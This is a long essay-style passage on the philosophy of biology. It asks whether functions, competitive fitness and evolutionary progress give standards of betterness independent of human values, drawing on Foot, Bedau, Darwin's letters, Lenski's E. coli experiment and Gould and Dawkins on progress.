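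Paul Sheldon Davies, in *Norms of Nature* (2001), doubts that natural selection supplies a norm either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects to how selection theorists sort traits into kinds. If a thing counts as a heart only because it can do what selection favoured hearts for doing, then a thing that can't pump isn't a heart. No heart could then fail to do what hearts do.

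Ema Sullivan-Bissett replied in 2017 that membership of the kind should also depend on structure. This seems right, since a surgeon can identify a heart by its chambers, valves and position before finding out how well it pumps. Davies and Arno Wouters also doubt that malfunction matters much to biologists when they attribute functions. Sullivan-Bissett answers that malfunction matters to philosophers who want a naturalistic account of the mind, even if biologists can manage without it. In any case, a distinction can be real without being useful to biologists.

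Selection may also have favoured a trait for different reasons at different times, which is a more awkward problem. Feathers might have spread because they attracted mates, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped with flight. A feather that is excellent for display but useless for flying is good by one part of this history and bad by another. Godfrey-Smith has proposed that only recent selection counts, but many critics remain unconvinced. Christie and colleagues (2022) add that a trait can help its bearers when it is rare and harm them when it is common, or the reverse. Samir Okasha replies that this may matter less if populations usually settle into a stable balance. In the messier cases, which don't seem to include hearts, a human decision about which period of history to count could help determine which feather is better, just as a choice of weights helps determine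 a composite score.

Other philosophers base functions on how an organism maintains itself. On this view, a part has a function when it helps to maintain the system that maintains it. The heart, for example, keeps blood moving around the body, and the blood brings oxygen to the heart's own cells. A function therefore contributes to the organism's continued existence, which sounds like a benefit to the organism.

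### Marbles, woodpeckers and what is good for a plant

From the 1940s onwards, several theorists tried to define goals without mentioning benefit. They proposed that a system has a goal if it keeps returning to some state from different starting points and despite disturbances. For example, mammals keep their blood at about 90 per cent water. When the level shifts, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the level returns to normal.

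Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, objects that a marble in a bowl behaves in the same way. Wherever you push it, it rolls back to the bottom, but it isn't trying to get there. Making the system more complicated doesn't give it a goal either. Bedau's example is a pendulum hanging on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a waterfall, with the length of the band depending on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge.

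He argues that the missing element is value. A woodpecker benefits from finding the grubs it hunts for, whereas nothing need benefit when the marble comes to rest. If a creature kept its balance with an organ that worked like a marble in a bowl, the same rolling motion would be *for* something, because it would make the creature better off.

Searle might welcome Bedau's return to values, but Bedau denies that a goal depends on human interest in it. Nobody cares about most organisms' goals, and there are surely species that nobody will ever discover. Conversely, a person could care very much whether the marble reached the bottom of the bowl without giving the marble a goal.

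Under Bedau's definition of benefit, X is good for Y if Y has interests of its own, those interests don't depend on any value a third party places on Y, and X promotes them or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, though the plant presumably has no feelings about it. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a continual supply of water, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off.

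The argument is weakest where it distinguishes plants from whirlpools. Bedau says that explaining the distinction would take a theory of value, which he doesn't provide, and he relies on most people agreeing about where to draw the line. Searle could say that we agree because we are fond of living things. Bedau also leaves open what values ultimately are. He says that if observers project value onto the world, they may project goals onto it too.

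Our fondness for living things poorly explains how we judge what is good or bad for them. A gardener who hates the ivy on her wall knows that rain is good for it and weedkiller is bad for it. She relies on facts about the ivy, and if she judged by her own preferences, she would get both answers wrong.

### Good roots in an oak

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes Foot as a lifelong defender of the objectivity of morality. She holds that the standard for judging an organism comes from the kind of living thing it is. In a passage from *Natural Goodness* (2001) that Schwartz (2017) quotes, she calls this goodness "intrinsic or 'autonomous'" because it depends directly on how an individual relates to the "life form" of its species. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots to draw up water and stay upright in a gale, so such roots are good in an oak, though they needn't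 be good in a plant that lives differently.

Foot takes the idea of a life form from Michael Thompson, who starts from sentences such as "cats have four legs" and "cherries bloom in spring". These sentences describe a kind rather than all or even most of its members. Millum's example is that human beings have thirty-two teeth, although a great many people don't. We can combine such a sentence with a fact about an individual to judge whether something is wrong with it. If cats have four legs and this cat has three, it has a defect. Lacking a sting is a defect in a worker bee but not in a wolf.

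Foot saw that this account is incomplete. Hearts make a thumping sound, but there would be nothing wrong with a heart that pumped silently. She therefore counts only features that play a part in the organism's development, self-maintenance or reproduction, which also answers Searle's example of the noisy heart.

Thompson argues in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness* that we rely on life forms even to describe living things. Cell division is reproduction in a bacterium, but growth or self-maintenance in a California condor. We can't tell which is happening from the dividing cell alone, because we also need to know what kind of living thing it belongs to. If Thompson is right, anyone who says that a condor is growing already relies on its life form, and can hardly object to using that life form to say that the condor is growing badly.

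Millum objects that neither Foot nor Thompson seriously explains how we find out which of these sentences are true. Stags, for example, might have antlers to fight off predators, to fight each other, or both. Evolutionary biologists can sometimes settle such questions. Male katydids, relatives of crickets, often give their mates a parcel of food, which might be an investment in their young or a way to prolong mating. Darryl Gwynne traced the origins of the parcels through the family tree and studied how their size related to the transfer of sperm. He found that in most of the species concerned, the parcels' function was to prolong mating. Millum concludes that when the two approaches disagree, we should side with evolutionary biology.

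Members of one species can also live in different ways. Among bluegill sunfish, some males grow large and guard nests, while others stay small and slip into those nests to fertilise the eggs. It isn't clear that either is *the* way a male bluegill lives, or that the small males are defective.

Foot's defenders reply that this kind of criticism addresses a different question from hers. Foot herself says that calling a feature an adaptation is a claim about the history of the species, whereas saying it has a function is a claim about its place in the lives of individuals at a given time. Settegast, reviewing later work on Foot, says that Foot's early critics interpreted her in terms of scientific biology, which made her own biology look naive and out of date. On the defenders' reading, a life form is what a naturalist describes when she says how otters live, which she can do without a theory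 of how otters came about.

The two claims do differ, since a trait that selection once favoured may be useless now. But the reply doesn't settle how to describe a species whose members differ. A naturalist could sensibly report that some male bluegills guard nests and others sneak into them. But if she may add a clause for every variety that survives, she needs a reason to leave out three-legged cats. The obvious reason is that a cat moves less well on three legs, which is a claim about what benefits a cat.

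### A weak heart, a tapeworm and a harmful gene

Suppose a deer in a forest that no human visits has a heart too weak for it to outrun wolves. The heart malfunctions on the selection account, is defective on Foot's account, and is bad for the deer on Bedau's. Cummins would say only that it contributes little to running. Searle would find fault with it only relative to a value that someone places on survival. He might accept the deer's own desire to escape as the source of that value, in which case the value wouldn't be a human one.

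The pork tapeworm holds on to the wall of the human gut with hooks and suckers. Firm hooks work as selection shaped them to, and they benefit the tapeworm, but the person carrying it would much prefer weak ones. Searle holds that we attribute functions relative to values we hold. Yet a parasitologist who wants to eradicate tapeworms can report that the hooks work very well. Searle could answer that she is speaking relative to the tapeworm's survival without valuing it herself. That answer keeps premise 2, since she has picked an end to measure by, but it gives up premise 3.

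Searle points out that on Wright's definition, spreading germs is the function of colds, because colds spread germs and wouldn't exist if they didn't. Hardly anyone would say that colds have a function. A selection theorist can reply that a cold is an episode in a person's life, not one of the person's organs. The virus does have parts that exist because earlier copies of them got it from one host to the next, and those parts can work well or badly. Calling them "excellent" probably sounds odd only because the word sounds like praise.

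Some genes spread even though they harm the animals that carry them. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, but certain genes get into more than half of the carrier's sperm or eggs, which biologists call meiotic drive. If an animal has ten offspring, an ordinary gene reaches five of them on average. A gene that gets into 90 per cent of the sperm or eggs but cuts the number of offspring to seven reaches an average of 6.3. In general, if a gene reaches a share k of the offspring and reduces their number by a fraction c, it spreads while it is rare as long as k(1 − c) is greater than ½.

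Millum says we should describe the function of such a gene in terms of the gene's success, not the organism's. If its mechanism broke down, the gene would be malfunctioning and the carrier would be better off. Foot couldn't count the mechanism as a natural good in the carrier, since it contributes nothing to the carrier's life and reduces its offspring. It is also hard to believe that the *gene* benefits. A stretch of DNA can persist and multiply, but when it comes to having interests, it seems more like the whirlpool than the plant.

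A selection theorist can accept that the gene performs its function even though nobody benefits. Bedau would disagree. In a 1991 paper, he imagined a lifeless world in which crystals undergo natural selection, and he held that nothing there has a function. If he is right, selection alone doesn't give a thing a function, and something must also be better or worse off. Neither view makes functions depend on what humans value.

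### Working properly, faring well and mattering to others

The deer's heart gives a defender a standard of working properly that humans didn't set and that doesn't depend on their approval. Premise 3 as the critic stated it is therefore false, unless Searle's dilemma succeeds. But the standard is narrower than it may look. A function often requires enough of something, not as much as possible. Blood with more than the usual share of water isn't better blood, and a heart that beats twice as fast at rest isn't twice as good. The standard also depends on the kind of living thing. Thompson notes that failing to tell two colours apart is a defect in one type of animal and not in another. Bees see ultraviolet light and humans don't, but that doesn't make human eyes defective. To say that bees see better in this respect, we need a basis for comparison that applies to both, and each eye's function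 doesn't tell us how to rank them.

We can call an organism better off only if we credit it with interests as well as working parts. That is easy with a deer, plausible with an oak, and doubtful with a gene. Interests too give us comparisons that don't depend on us, but mostly between an organism's condition and what it might have been. Ivy is better off after rain than in a drought, but hardly anyone would know how to judge whether it is then better off than an oak.

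Neither kind of standard automatically gives anyone else a reason to care. Foot hoped for more in the human case, because she thought virtues such as justice are good in people as deep roots are good in oaks. Millum answers that evolution is unlikely to have made us as virtuous as possible. Levy (2009) allows that Foot may have described some sort of goodness but denies that it can be a foundation for practical rationality. A person who has her wisdom teeth out no longer has the thirty-two teeth of the human life form, but she may have no reason to regret it. Even Thompson doesn't think we learn to take justice seriously by studying our species from outside. He says we know it from within, and that at a certain level our confidence in it must be "groundless".

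The difference between what is good for a living thing and what we have reason to do is easier to see with other species. A doctor can agree that a tapeworm is a perfect specimen and that a drug would be very bad for it, and still have good reason to prescribe the drug.

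## Competitive fitness

We can use the functions of hearts and eyes to compare one deer's heart with another's, but not to rank a snake against a worm. Charles Darwin considered comparing any two living things by putting them in the same place and seeing which one drives out the other.

Darwin described the idea in a letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker on 31 December 1858, eleven months before he published *The Origin of Species*. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, Hooker had written five days earlier that he could not abide Darwin's linking of "highness" with wide-ranging species, which he thought the plants of Australia contradicted. Darwin answered that he intended to avoid the word "higher". He doubted that "any one has a definite idea what is meant by higher", except in groups that we can loosely compare with man. The critic makes a similar point, that the usual scale of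 higher and lower animals relies on a human standard and becomes vague when the animals stop resembling us.

Darwin then offered a second sense of the word, which he called "competitive highness", though he wished he could invent a better expression. If his theory was right, the organisms of an early geological period would be "beaten hollow" by those now living in the same region, and would die out. He also expected more species from Asia, the largest territory, to beat Australian species than the reverse.

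An organism can have competitive highness and still be simple. Darwin imagined that *Typhlops*, a blind snake that looks like a worm, might drive out true earthworms. He considered *Typhlops* a degraded snake, so its success would be a step down for its class, though replacing worms with snakes would give the country more highly organised inhabitants. He found it just as easy to believe that the earthworms would win.

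He also wrote that he could see no way to test competitive highness, yet in the same letter he treated some evidence as relevant. European plants had spread widely in Australia, while he knew of no Australian plant that had established itself in Europe. He told Hooker that he would have to concede, or "strike my colours", if more than one or two Australian plants had truly naturalised in India. His theory was therefore testable, because he could name evidence that would defeat it, but he couldn't stage a contest between living species and extinct ones.

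Darwin put much of this into *The Origin of Species* (1859). He says that naturalists have not agreed on what "high" and "low" mean, but that recent forms must be higher in one sense, because each new species had some advantage over others in the struggle for life. He suggests that crustaceans that are not the highest of their class may have beaten the highest molluscs. He also expects that if people released all the plants and animals of Great Britain in New Zealand, many would spread and exterminate natives, but he doubts that many New Zealand species could gain a place in Britain. From this point of view, he writes, British species "may be said to be higher". He adds that the most skilful naturalist could not have foreseen this result by examining the species of the two countries. This helps the defender, because it means the ranking didn't come from a naturalist's idea of what a superior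 plant looks like.

Darwin Online's comparison of the editions of *On the Origin of Species* shows that Darwin changed his mind about whether improvement in organisms could be tested. In 1861 he removed a sentence saying he saw no way to test it and wrote instead of "this fundamental test of victory in the battle for life". He also added a second standard, the specialisation of an organism's organs. The two standards would give opposite rankings if a simple animal drove out a complicated one.

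### How biologists measure fitness

Biologists distinguish two kinds of fitness. Absolute fitness is how fast a type of organism multiplies, for example the factor by which a population of bacteria grows in a day. Relative fitness is how fast one type multiplies compared with another in the same environment. If a drought halves the number of seeds every plant in a field produces, the plants' absolute fitness falls but their relative fitness stays the same.

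To measure relative fitness, experimenters can mix two types, count both, let them grow, and count them again. They then calculate

w = ln(A end / A start) / ln(B end / B start)

where A and B are the numbers of each type and ln is the natural logarithm. If w is above 1, type A multiplied faster.

Suppose that type A grows 128-fold and type B grows 64-fold. A has doubled seven times, since 2⁷ = 128, and B six times, since 2⁶ = 64. Each logarithm is the number of doublings times ln 2, which cancels, so w = 7/6, or about 1.17. If the two types started in equal numbers, A now makes up two-thirds of the mixture. If the experimenter moves a small sample to a fresh flask each day and both types keep growing at these rates, the ratio of A to B doubles daily and reaches 1,024 to 1 after ten days.

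Humans chose this formula, and some biologists use another, the rate at which the logarithm of A/B changes. The two formulas can give different answers about which of two advantages is larger. But as long as both types are growing, the choice of formula doesn't change which type counts as the winner of a given contest, because w is above 1 exactly when A's share of the mixture has risen.

The formula also shows that a claim about fitness must specify a rival and an environment. "A has a fitness of 1.17" is as incomplete as "philosophy is better than pushpin". A may do worse against a third type, or against B in warmer water.

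### Is "survival of the fittest" a tautology?

The phrase "survival of the fittest" appears in later editions of the *Origin*, and critics have long complained that it is empty. If "the fittest" just means "those that survive", the phrase means only that survivors survive. The same complaint applies to the sealed flask in which one strain of bacteria replaced another. If being fitter just means ending up more numerous, anyone who says the surviving strain was better at competing is only repeating that it survived.

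Darwin sometimes reasoned in a way that invites this complaint. In his letter to Hooker, he writes that two North American plants spreading in Europe, *Erigeron canadensis* and *Anacharis*, "must have some advantage" over European plants, "yet who could discover it?" If our only evidence of the advantage is that the plants spread, citing it does little to explain why they spread.

In an influential 1979 reply, the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty argued that fitness is a propensity, a tendency to produce a certain result. Fragility is a familiar example, since a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. In the same way, an organism's fitness is the number of descendants we should expect it to leave in a given environment, not the number it happens to leave. If a falling tree kills one of two identical deer, the other wasn't fitter, even though it leaves more offspring.

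On this view, a fitter type can lose through bad luck, especially when there are only a few of each type. This means "the fitter type survived" is sometimes false, so it is not a tautology.

The definition needs some repair because an average can hide how much results vary. For example, one annual plant might always leave two offspring, while another leaves one in bad years and three in good ones. If good and bad years alternate, both average two offspring, but after two years the first plant has four descendants and the second has three. Biologists have to account for this variation when they work out which type will multiply faster. That makes fitness harder to calculate, but it doesn't make it depend on anyone's preferences.

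The new version of the slogan still seems almost trivial, since the type with the greater tendency to leave descendants will usually leave more. But biologists make more specific claims, for example that cells with a certain mutation are fitter when sugar is scarce. Such a claim could easily be false, because faster machinery for taking up sugar might use so much energy that the cells with it divided more slowly. The claim that the strain in the flask was better at getting scarce sugar is also specific, and we could check it by measuring how fast each strain takes up sugar on its own.

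### Twelve flasks and a freezer

Darwin could not make living species compete with their extinct ancestors, but the biologist Richard Lenski found a way to do it with bacteria. In 1988 he put the same strain of *Escherichia coli* into twelve flasks, and the experiment is still running, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* (2026).

*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment's routine. Every day someone moves 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, which takes roughly 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the team freezes samples at −80°C. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants.

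To tell the competitors apart, the researchers use a genetic marker that makes one type form red colonies and the other white on a special plate. The marker doesn't affect fitness in this medium. They mix equal volumes of the two types, count the colonies from a sample, let the mixture grow, and count again.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski had used such contests in 2013 to follow fitness over 50,000 generations. They wanted to know whether it was approaching a ceiling, so they fitted two curves to the results, with t as the number of generations:

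- w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431), which can never rise above about 1.70
- w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950, which rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling

Both curves fitted well, but the one without a ceiling fitted much better. At 50,000 generations, it gives a fitness of about 1.70 relative to the ancestor, against 1.64 for the other.

Two years later, Lenski and colleagues tested both curves on bacteria from later generations. They ran more than 1,100 contests with samples taken from nine of the populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. Under the curve with a ceiling, fitness would rise by 1.3 per cent over those 20,000 generations, and under the other by 3.9 per cent. It actually rose by 5.1 per cent, and the average rose in each interval in all nine populations.

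These results don't prove that fitness can rise forever, since a curve with a much higher ceiling might fit too. The formula without a ceiling gives a fitness of only about 2.25 after a million generations, so it would take a very long time to tell. The test does weaken the charge of tautology, though. If "fitter" only meant "survived", there would have been nothing to predict, but the researchers used old contests to predict contests that hadn't yet taken place, and one prediction came much closer than the other.

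The frozen ancestors also help us say what the bacteria have become better at, which gives the rising fitness figures a concrete meaning. A mutation can spread because it helps bacteria compete with their current neighbours, and it may be useless once those neighbours are gone. Lenski and colleagues argue that if bacteria keep gaining on a distant ancestor, they must be getting better at dealing with the constant parts of their environment. In this experiment, those are mainly the medium, the temperature and the daily cycle of plenty and hunger.

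The Ukrainian news site Focus reports that the experiment passed 80,000 generations in 2024, with fitness still rising but more and more slowly.

Even so, the total gain is modest. *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* (2015) gives a range from 1 to about 1.8. It suggests that this is because the flasks are comfortable for bacteria and because the ancestor, which microbiologists had kept in laboratories for decades, was probably well adapted already. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* (2026) found that bacteria in a different medium, where they were short of nitrogen, became 56 per cent fitter than their immediate ancestors within 1,000 generations. Lenski's populations needed at least 20,000 generations for a similar gain. Each figure compares bacteria with their own ancestors in their own medium, so the similar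 gains do not show that the nitrogen-starved bacteria are as good as Lenski's at the same thing.

Bacteria that become better at competing can also become worse in other ways. *The stagnation paradox* (2021) explains that a fitter strain does not necessarily grow faster when alone, contrary to common belief. Lenski's evolved populations outgrow their ancestor when they share a flask with it, but when grown separately they produce fewer cells from the same amount of sugar, partly because the evolved cells are larger. *Hunger Artists* (2011) reports a similar trade-off in yeast, where strains adapted to scarce carbon do worse when carbon is plentiful.

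One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that the ancestor can't use. Lenski and colleagues left this population out of their measurements, even though it might seem the most impressive of the twelve. Its results in the standard contest depend so strongly on how crowded the flask is, and on how many of each type are present, that the contest no longer gives a suitable measure of its fitness.

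### Yeast that loses to its ancestors

We usually assume that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if C is better than B, and B is better than A, then C is better than A. Darwin probably assumed this about his battle for life. He wrote that living species would beat those of the Eocene, which would beat those of the Secondary period, which would beat those of the Palaeozoic. The natural inference is that living species would also beat Palaeozoic ones.

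Lenski and colleagues made the same assumption when they measured later bacteria against an evolved strain instead of the original ancestor. They had some evidence for it from an earlier study of one of the populations, in which de Visser and Lenski ran hundreds of contests among 21 samples and found no significant departure from transitivity.

*Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) complicates this. It used two of the contests in each trio of strains to predict the third. In several trios the prediction was wrong, typically by around 20 percentage points in either direction. The paper calls any such error nontransitivity, which is looser than the usual meaning. If B beats A and C beats B, C may still beat A, but by much less than expected. A true reversal, in which C loses to A, is rarer.

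In 1983, Paquin and Adams reported that some of their later yeasts did worse than distant predecessors, although each had replaced the yeast before it. For decades this was the best-known example of a descendant losing to its ancestor. But Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, think that Paquin and Adams were comparing cousins that lived side by side, not ancestors and descendants. Paquin and Adams counted four replacements in 245 generations. Even the strongest helpful mutations known in such conditions would need at least 150 generations to take over a population of that size, so four in a row would need about 600.

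They found a clearer case among about 600 populations of yeast they had kept for 1,000 generations. In one population, they were surprised to find that yeast from the end of the experiment lost to the ancestor. They thawed yeast from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 of that population and made each compete with the others. The middle yeast was 3.8 per cent fitter than the ancestor, and the last was 1.2 per cent fitter than the middle one. The last should have beaten the ancestor by about 5 per cent, but it often lost.

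The explanation is a "killer" virus carried by the ancestor, which makes yeast release a poison and also makes it immune to that poison. Each yeast cell contains about a hundred copies of the virus, and these compete with one another inside the cell. Mutant viruses that no longer made the poison crowded out the original, so by generation 335 the yeast had stopped poisoning its neighbours but was still immune. With no poison left in the flask, immunity no longer helped a yeast cell, and by generation 1,000 it had gone too.

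Over the same period, the yeast had gained helpful mutations in its own DNA, which is why each version beat the one before. But when the researchers put it back with the ancestor, the last yeast was exposed to the poison again and had no defence. To check this, they removed the virus from the ancestor and repeated the contest. The last yeast now won by 4.3 per cent, whatever the starting mixture.

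When the virus is present, the winner depends on the starting mixture. If most of the cells at the start are ancestors, they release a lot of poison and win, but if enough are descendants, the descendants win. So even for two named competitors in a named medium, the question of which is fitter has no answer unless the starting proportions are given.

Buskirk and colleagues demonstrated the full reversal in only one population, but the changes that led to it were common. Of the 142 populations they checked, about half had wholly or partly lost the ability to kill, and about a tenth had lost both killing and immunity.

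In their commentary *Failure to progress*, Greig and Ono (2021) say the experiments confirm that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. This is true if we measure fitness against the ancestor. The yeast lost to that ancestor, which it hadn't competed against for hundreds of generations, but no step made it less fit than the rivals it had at the time.

Competitive superiority is still real within each contest, which has a definite result once we fix the conditions. Paper beats rock, even though rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper. But we can't infer a single ranking from such a set of results. To say which of the three yeasts is best, we have to decide which opponents and mixtures count, and how much, and that decision can change the answer.

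### Hard pebbles and hungry bacteria

Pigeon fanciers breed birds with fan-shaped tails because they like how the tails look. In a fancier's loft, the birds with the finest tails leave the most young, so a measure that people value helps determine which birds multiply. In the sealed flask, types that reproduce faster become more common whether or not anyone chooses reproduction as the measure.

The critic suspected that we relied on a human fondness for winning when we called one strain "the winner". We can instead say that the strain's share rose from half of the cells to all of them. Its relative fitness was above 1, and would have been even if every human had hoped for the opposite. These facts show, without any human valuing, that one strain became more numerous than the other, but they don't yet show that it was better.

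Suppose a stream contains equal numbers of hard and soft pebbles. As they knock together, the soft ones wear down to sand, and after a thousand years nearly all the pebbles left are hard. The stream has sorted the pebbles by hardness, though no one chose that measure. Are the hard pebbles better at anything?

Some people will say that hard pebbles are better than soft ones because they are better at resisting wear. We can test this by shaking both kinds in a drum, and the result doesn't depend on whether anyone has a use for durable stones. If so, the bacteria are an easy case, and premise 3, which makes superiority depend on what humans value, fails even for pebbles. But soft pebbles are then better at turning into sand, so whoever describes the pebbles decides which kind counts as better, as with the stones that two streams laid down in different orders.

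Others will say that the hard pebbles last longer but aren't better. If so, sorting isn't enough to make one thing better than another, and the defender has to find something the bacteria have and the pebbles lack.

Rivalry distinguishes cells from pebbles, but not from all lifeless things. A cell that takes up sugar leaves less for the others, whereas a hard pebble doesn't survive by taking anything from a soft one. But when large and small crystals sit in the same solution, the small ones can dissolve while the large ones grow from the same material. It would be strange to call the large crystals more skilful competitors.

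A more important difference is that bacteria reproduce and pass on their traits. A stream can only remove pebbles from its existing supply, whereas selection among bacteria can build on earlier changes for thousands of generations. This is how their machinery for taking up sugar got its selected function, but no part of either strain exists because its ancestors starved.

This gives the defender an answer if the critic says that the losing strain was "better at starving". Pebbles aren't for anything, so crediting soft ones with making sand is as accurate as crediting hard ones with lasting. But the losing strain's machinery is for bringing in sugar, not for starving, and it does its job badly when it brings in too little. The standard that makes one strain better than the other therefore doesn't come from us.

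The second answer about pebbles is more convincing, because it explains why most people hesitate to call a pebble better at something but don't hesitate with bacteria. But if sorting isn't enough to make something better, winning isn't either, so a defender who points to a victory still has to say what the victor did better. This can be less impressive than the victory. For example, two of the yeast populations contained viruses that had lost most of the gene for the poison and couldn't make it. These viruses probably outcompete complete ones because they take less time to copy, so what they do better is get themselves copied inside a cell.

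The strain that took over the flask was better than its rival at taking up scarce sugar. It was also better at competing with that rival in that broth when the two started in equal numbers. We can't infer that it would win if sugar were plentiful, that it would beat a third strain, or that winning was good for it. The flask is sealed, and cells that take up sugar faster finish it sooner, so the strain may have starved earlier than its slower rival would have alone.

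## Evolutionary progress without humans at the top

If bacteria can become better at competing for sugar, perhaps living things in general have become better over the past few billion years. Science Musings (1996) describes the common picture of evolution as a climb from slime through sponges, bugs, dinosaurs and apes to us. That picture relies on a human standard, because a change counts as an advance only when it leads towards us.

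*Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory* (De Cesare, 2026) defines progress as change towards the better, so fossils that show change don't by themselves show progress. *Evolutionary Success* (McShea, 2023) makes the same point about calling a species successful.

### Which animal stands for the group?

Darwin had trouble with such comparisons four years before he wrote to Hooker about "competitive highness". In a letter of 7 July 1854, published by the Darwin Correspondence Project, he agreed with the naturalist Edward Forbes that a mollusc may be higher than one articulate animal (a group that included insects and crustaceans) and lower than another. To judge which group was highest "as a whole", Darwin would compare the highest members of each rather than their archetypes, because nobody knew the basic plans of the two groups.

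Even with a perfect measure of evolutionary height, we would have to choose whether to compare groups by their highest members or their averages. Suppose three molluscs score 9, 2 and 2 on some scale, and three articulates score 6, 6 and 5. The molluscs have the highest member, but the articulates have the higher average, so the scores alone don't determine which group is higher as a whole.

Darwin didn't have a perfect measure either. He thought plants were especially hard to rank because they have no larval stages, and he wasn't sure that Hooker could tell a plant that had never developed far from one that had degenerated. He also noted on a slip of paper that the difference between high and low fish depends on whether we consider other classes too.

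### Huxley's measure and Simpson's list

In *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), the biologist Julian Huxley tried to define progress without mentioning humans, as a rise in the upper level of organisms' control over their environment and independence of it. Warm blood is an example, because it lets a mammal stay active on a cold night when a lizard can't. Like Darwin, Huxley looked at the highest organisms, not the average. He didn't count specialisations that lead a lineage into a dead end, and he concluded that only the human line could still make major progress.

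A human chose his measure, but it doesn't use humans as the standard, so they could in principle have done badly on it. Whether they rank highest depends on how we interpret it. Some bacteria form spores that survive drying, heat and years without food, which looks like great independence. Other bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, though we may not want to call that control. Humans do best if control means deliberately changing one's surroundings, but then the measure favours creatures that make plans.

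The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson was more cautious. In *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949), he considered several possible standards of progress, including complexity, adaptability, the replacement of one group by another, and awareness of the environment. He found that lineages could advance by one standard and not by another, and concluded that there have been many kinds of progress. Humans rank high by many of these standards, but Simpson didn't think this made any of them the standard for life as a whole. He found that life tends to expand into available space, which was the nearest thing to a general trend, though it too has exceptions.

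### Why complexity could rise without a push

Suppose we measure evolutionary progress by complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that evolution doesn't favour complexity, even though the most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago.

Gould reasoned that life began about as simple as a living thing can be. Kirkus Reviews describes this minimum as a wall on the left of the range of complexity, with room to expand only to the right. The descendants of the first organisms couldn't become much simpler, but some could become more complex. Even if later changes were as likely to simplify an organism as to complicate it, the range would widen toward greater complexity. Most organisms would remain near the wall, as bacteria have, and bacteria are still the most common form of life.

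In a small example, sixteen lineages start at complexity 1, the minimum. At each step, half the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, or stay where they are if they are already at level 1. After four steps, six lineages are at level 1, four at level 2, four at level 3, one at level 4 and one at level 5. The maximum has risen from 1 to 5 and the average from 1 to about 2.2. Yet level 1 is still the most common, and no lineage above level 1 was ever more likely to move up than down.

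Gould accepts that both the maximum and the average complexity of species may have grown, according to Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002), an article by one of his critics. He denies that this is progress because he thinks the growth is fundamentally random. But if more complexity were better, a random increase would still be an improvement. Gould's argument is therefore against a *tendency* to progress, and whether greater complexity counts as progress is a separate question.

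We can look for a tendency toward complexity by studying lineages well above the minimum possible complexity, which can become either simpler or more complex. Kirkus Reviews reports that Gould used fossils to show that descendants didn't always become more complex. This rules out a law that complexity always increases, but not a tendency to increase more often than not. If 60 per cent of changes made organisms more complex, many others could still make them simpler.

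Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, objects that complexity also has a ceiling, relying on an argument that the biologist George Williams published in 1966. Natural selection adds information to a population's genes in each generation, while copying errors remove some. The more information there is, the more the errors remove, so selection can maintain only a certain amount. Williams suggested that everything above the level of the simpler invertebrates may have had much the same amount since perhaps the Cambrian, which began about 540 million years ago. Yudkowsky infers that complexity will tend to rise if it starts far below the ceiling. If he is right, complexity did tend to rise early on, but that tendency ended long before humans existed.

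Williams's argument is about information in genes. Other measures of complexity, such as the number of cell types, might have changed differently over evolutionary time. We can't conclude from any of these measures that more complexity is better. Yudkowsky points out that humans have weak muscles, no fangs and a poor sense of smell, and that we can no longer make many of the nutrients we need. He regards the human brain as a change of emphasis rather than part of a general advance.

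Gould's alternative also relies on a standard. Kirkus Reviews summarises him as holding that bacteria are the most populous and successful kingdom. Bacteria are certainly numerous, but to conclude from this that they are the most successful assumes that numbers measure success. That assumption removes humans from the top of the ranking without explaining why the ranking is right.

### Better at its own way of life

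Richard Dawkins reviewed Gould's book in *Human Chauvinism* (1997). He agreed with Gould that we shouldn't measure progress by how closely animals approach human intelligence or complexity. But he thought Gould had rejected progress only by defining it in a human-centred way.

Dawkins defines evolutionary progress as the tendency of lineages to improve "their adaptive fit to their particular way of life", in a passage Tulip quotes in the discussion thread *Evolutionary Progress (Or Not)*. Lineages do this cumulatively, by adding features that work together. In the eye, for example, a patch of light-sensitive cells is useful by itself, a cup around it helps to show where the light comes from, and a lens sharpens the image. It would be very unlikely for so many parts to fit together without selection.

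Dawkins thinks arms races drive much of this progress. When gazelles become faster, slow cheetahs go hungry, so cheetahs become faster too, which puts slow gazelles in more danger. A change in the weather can reverse itself and make a once-useful thick coat a burden, but enemies that keep improving can push a lineage in one direction for a long time. He thinks arms races may last for millions of years but not for ever, because catastrophes wipe out whole groups and new groups then start again. Carnivorous dinosaurs and their prey had arms races, and carnivorous mammals and their prey later had similar ones.

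Catching prey is one of the selected functions of a cheetah's legs, so faster legs count as an improvement in this sense. The definition also avoids Gould's argument about the wall, because a lineage can improve by becoming simpler. For example, a parasite that loses its useless eyes and grows firmer hooks has made progress in Dawkins's sense.

However, an arms race may not benefit any of the animals in it. After a million years, cheetahs may catch no more gazelles than before, with both species spending more of their energy on running. In *On the Darwinian View of Progress*, published in the London Review of Books, the economist Amartya Sen contrasts judging progress by a species' characteristics with judging it by the quality of the lives its members can lead. A lineage could advance by Dawkins's standard while its members' lives got worse.

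### The Red Queen

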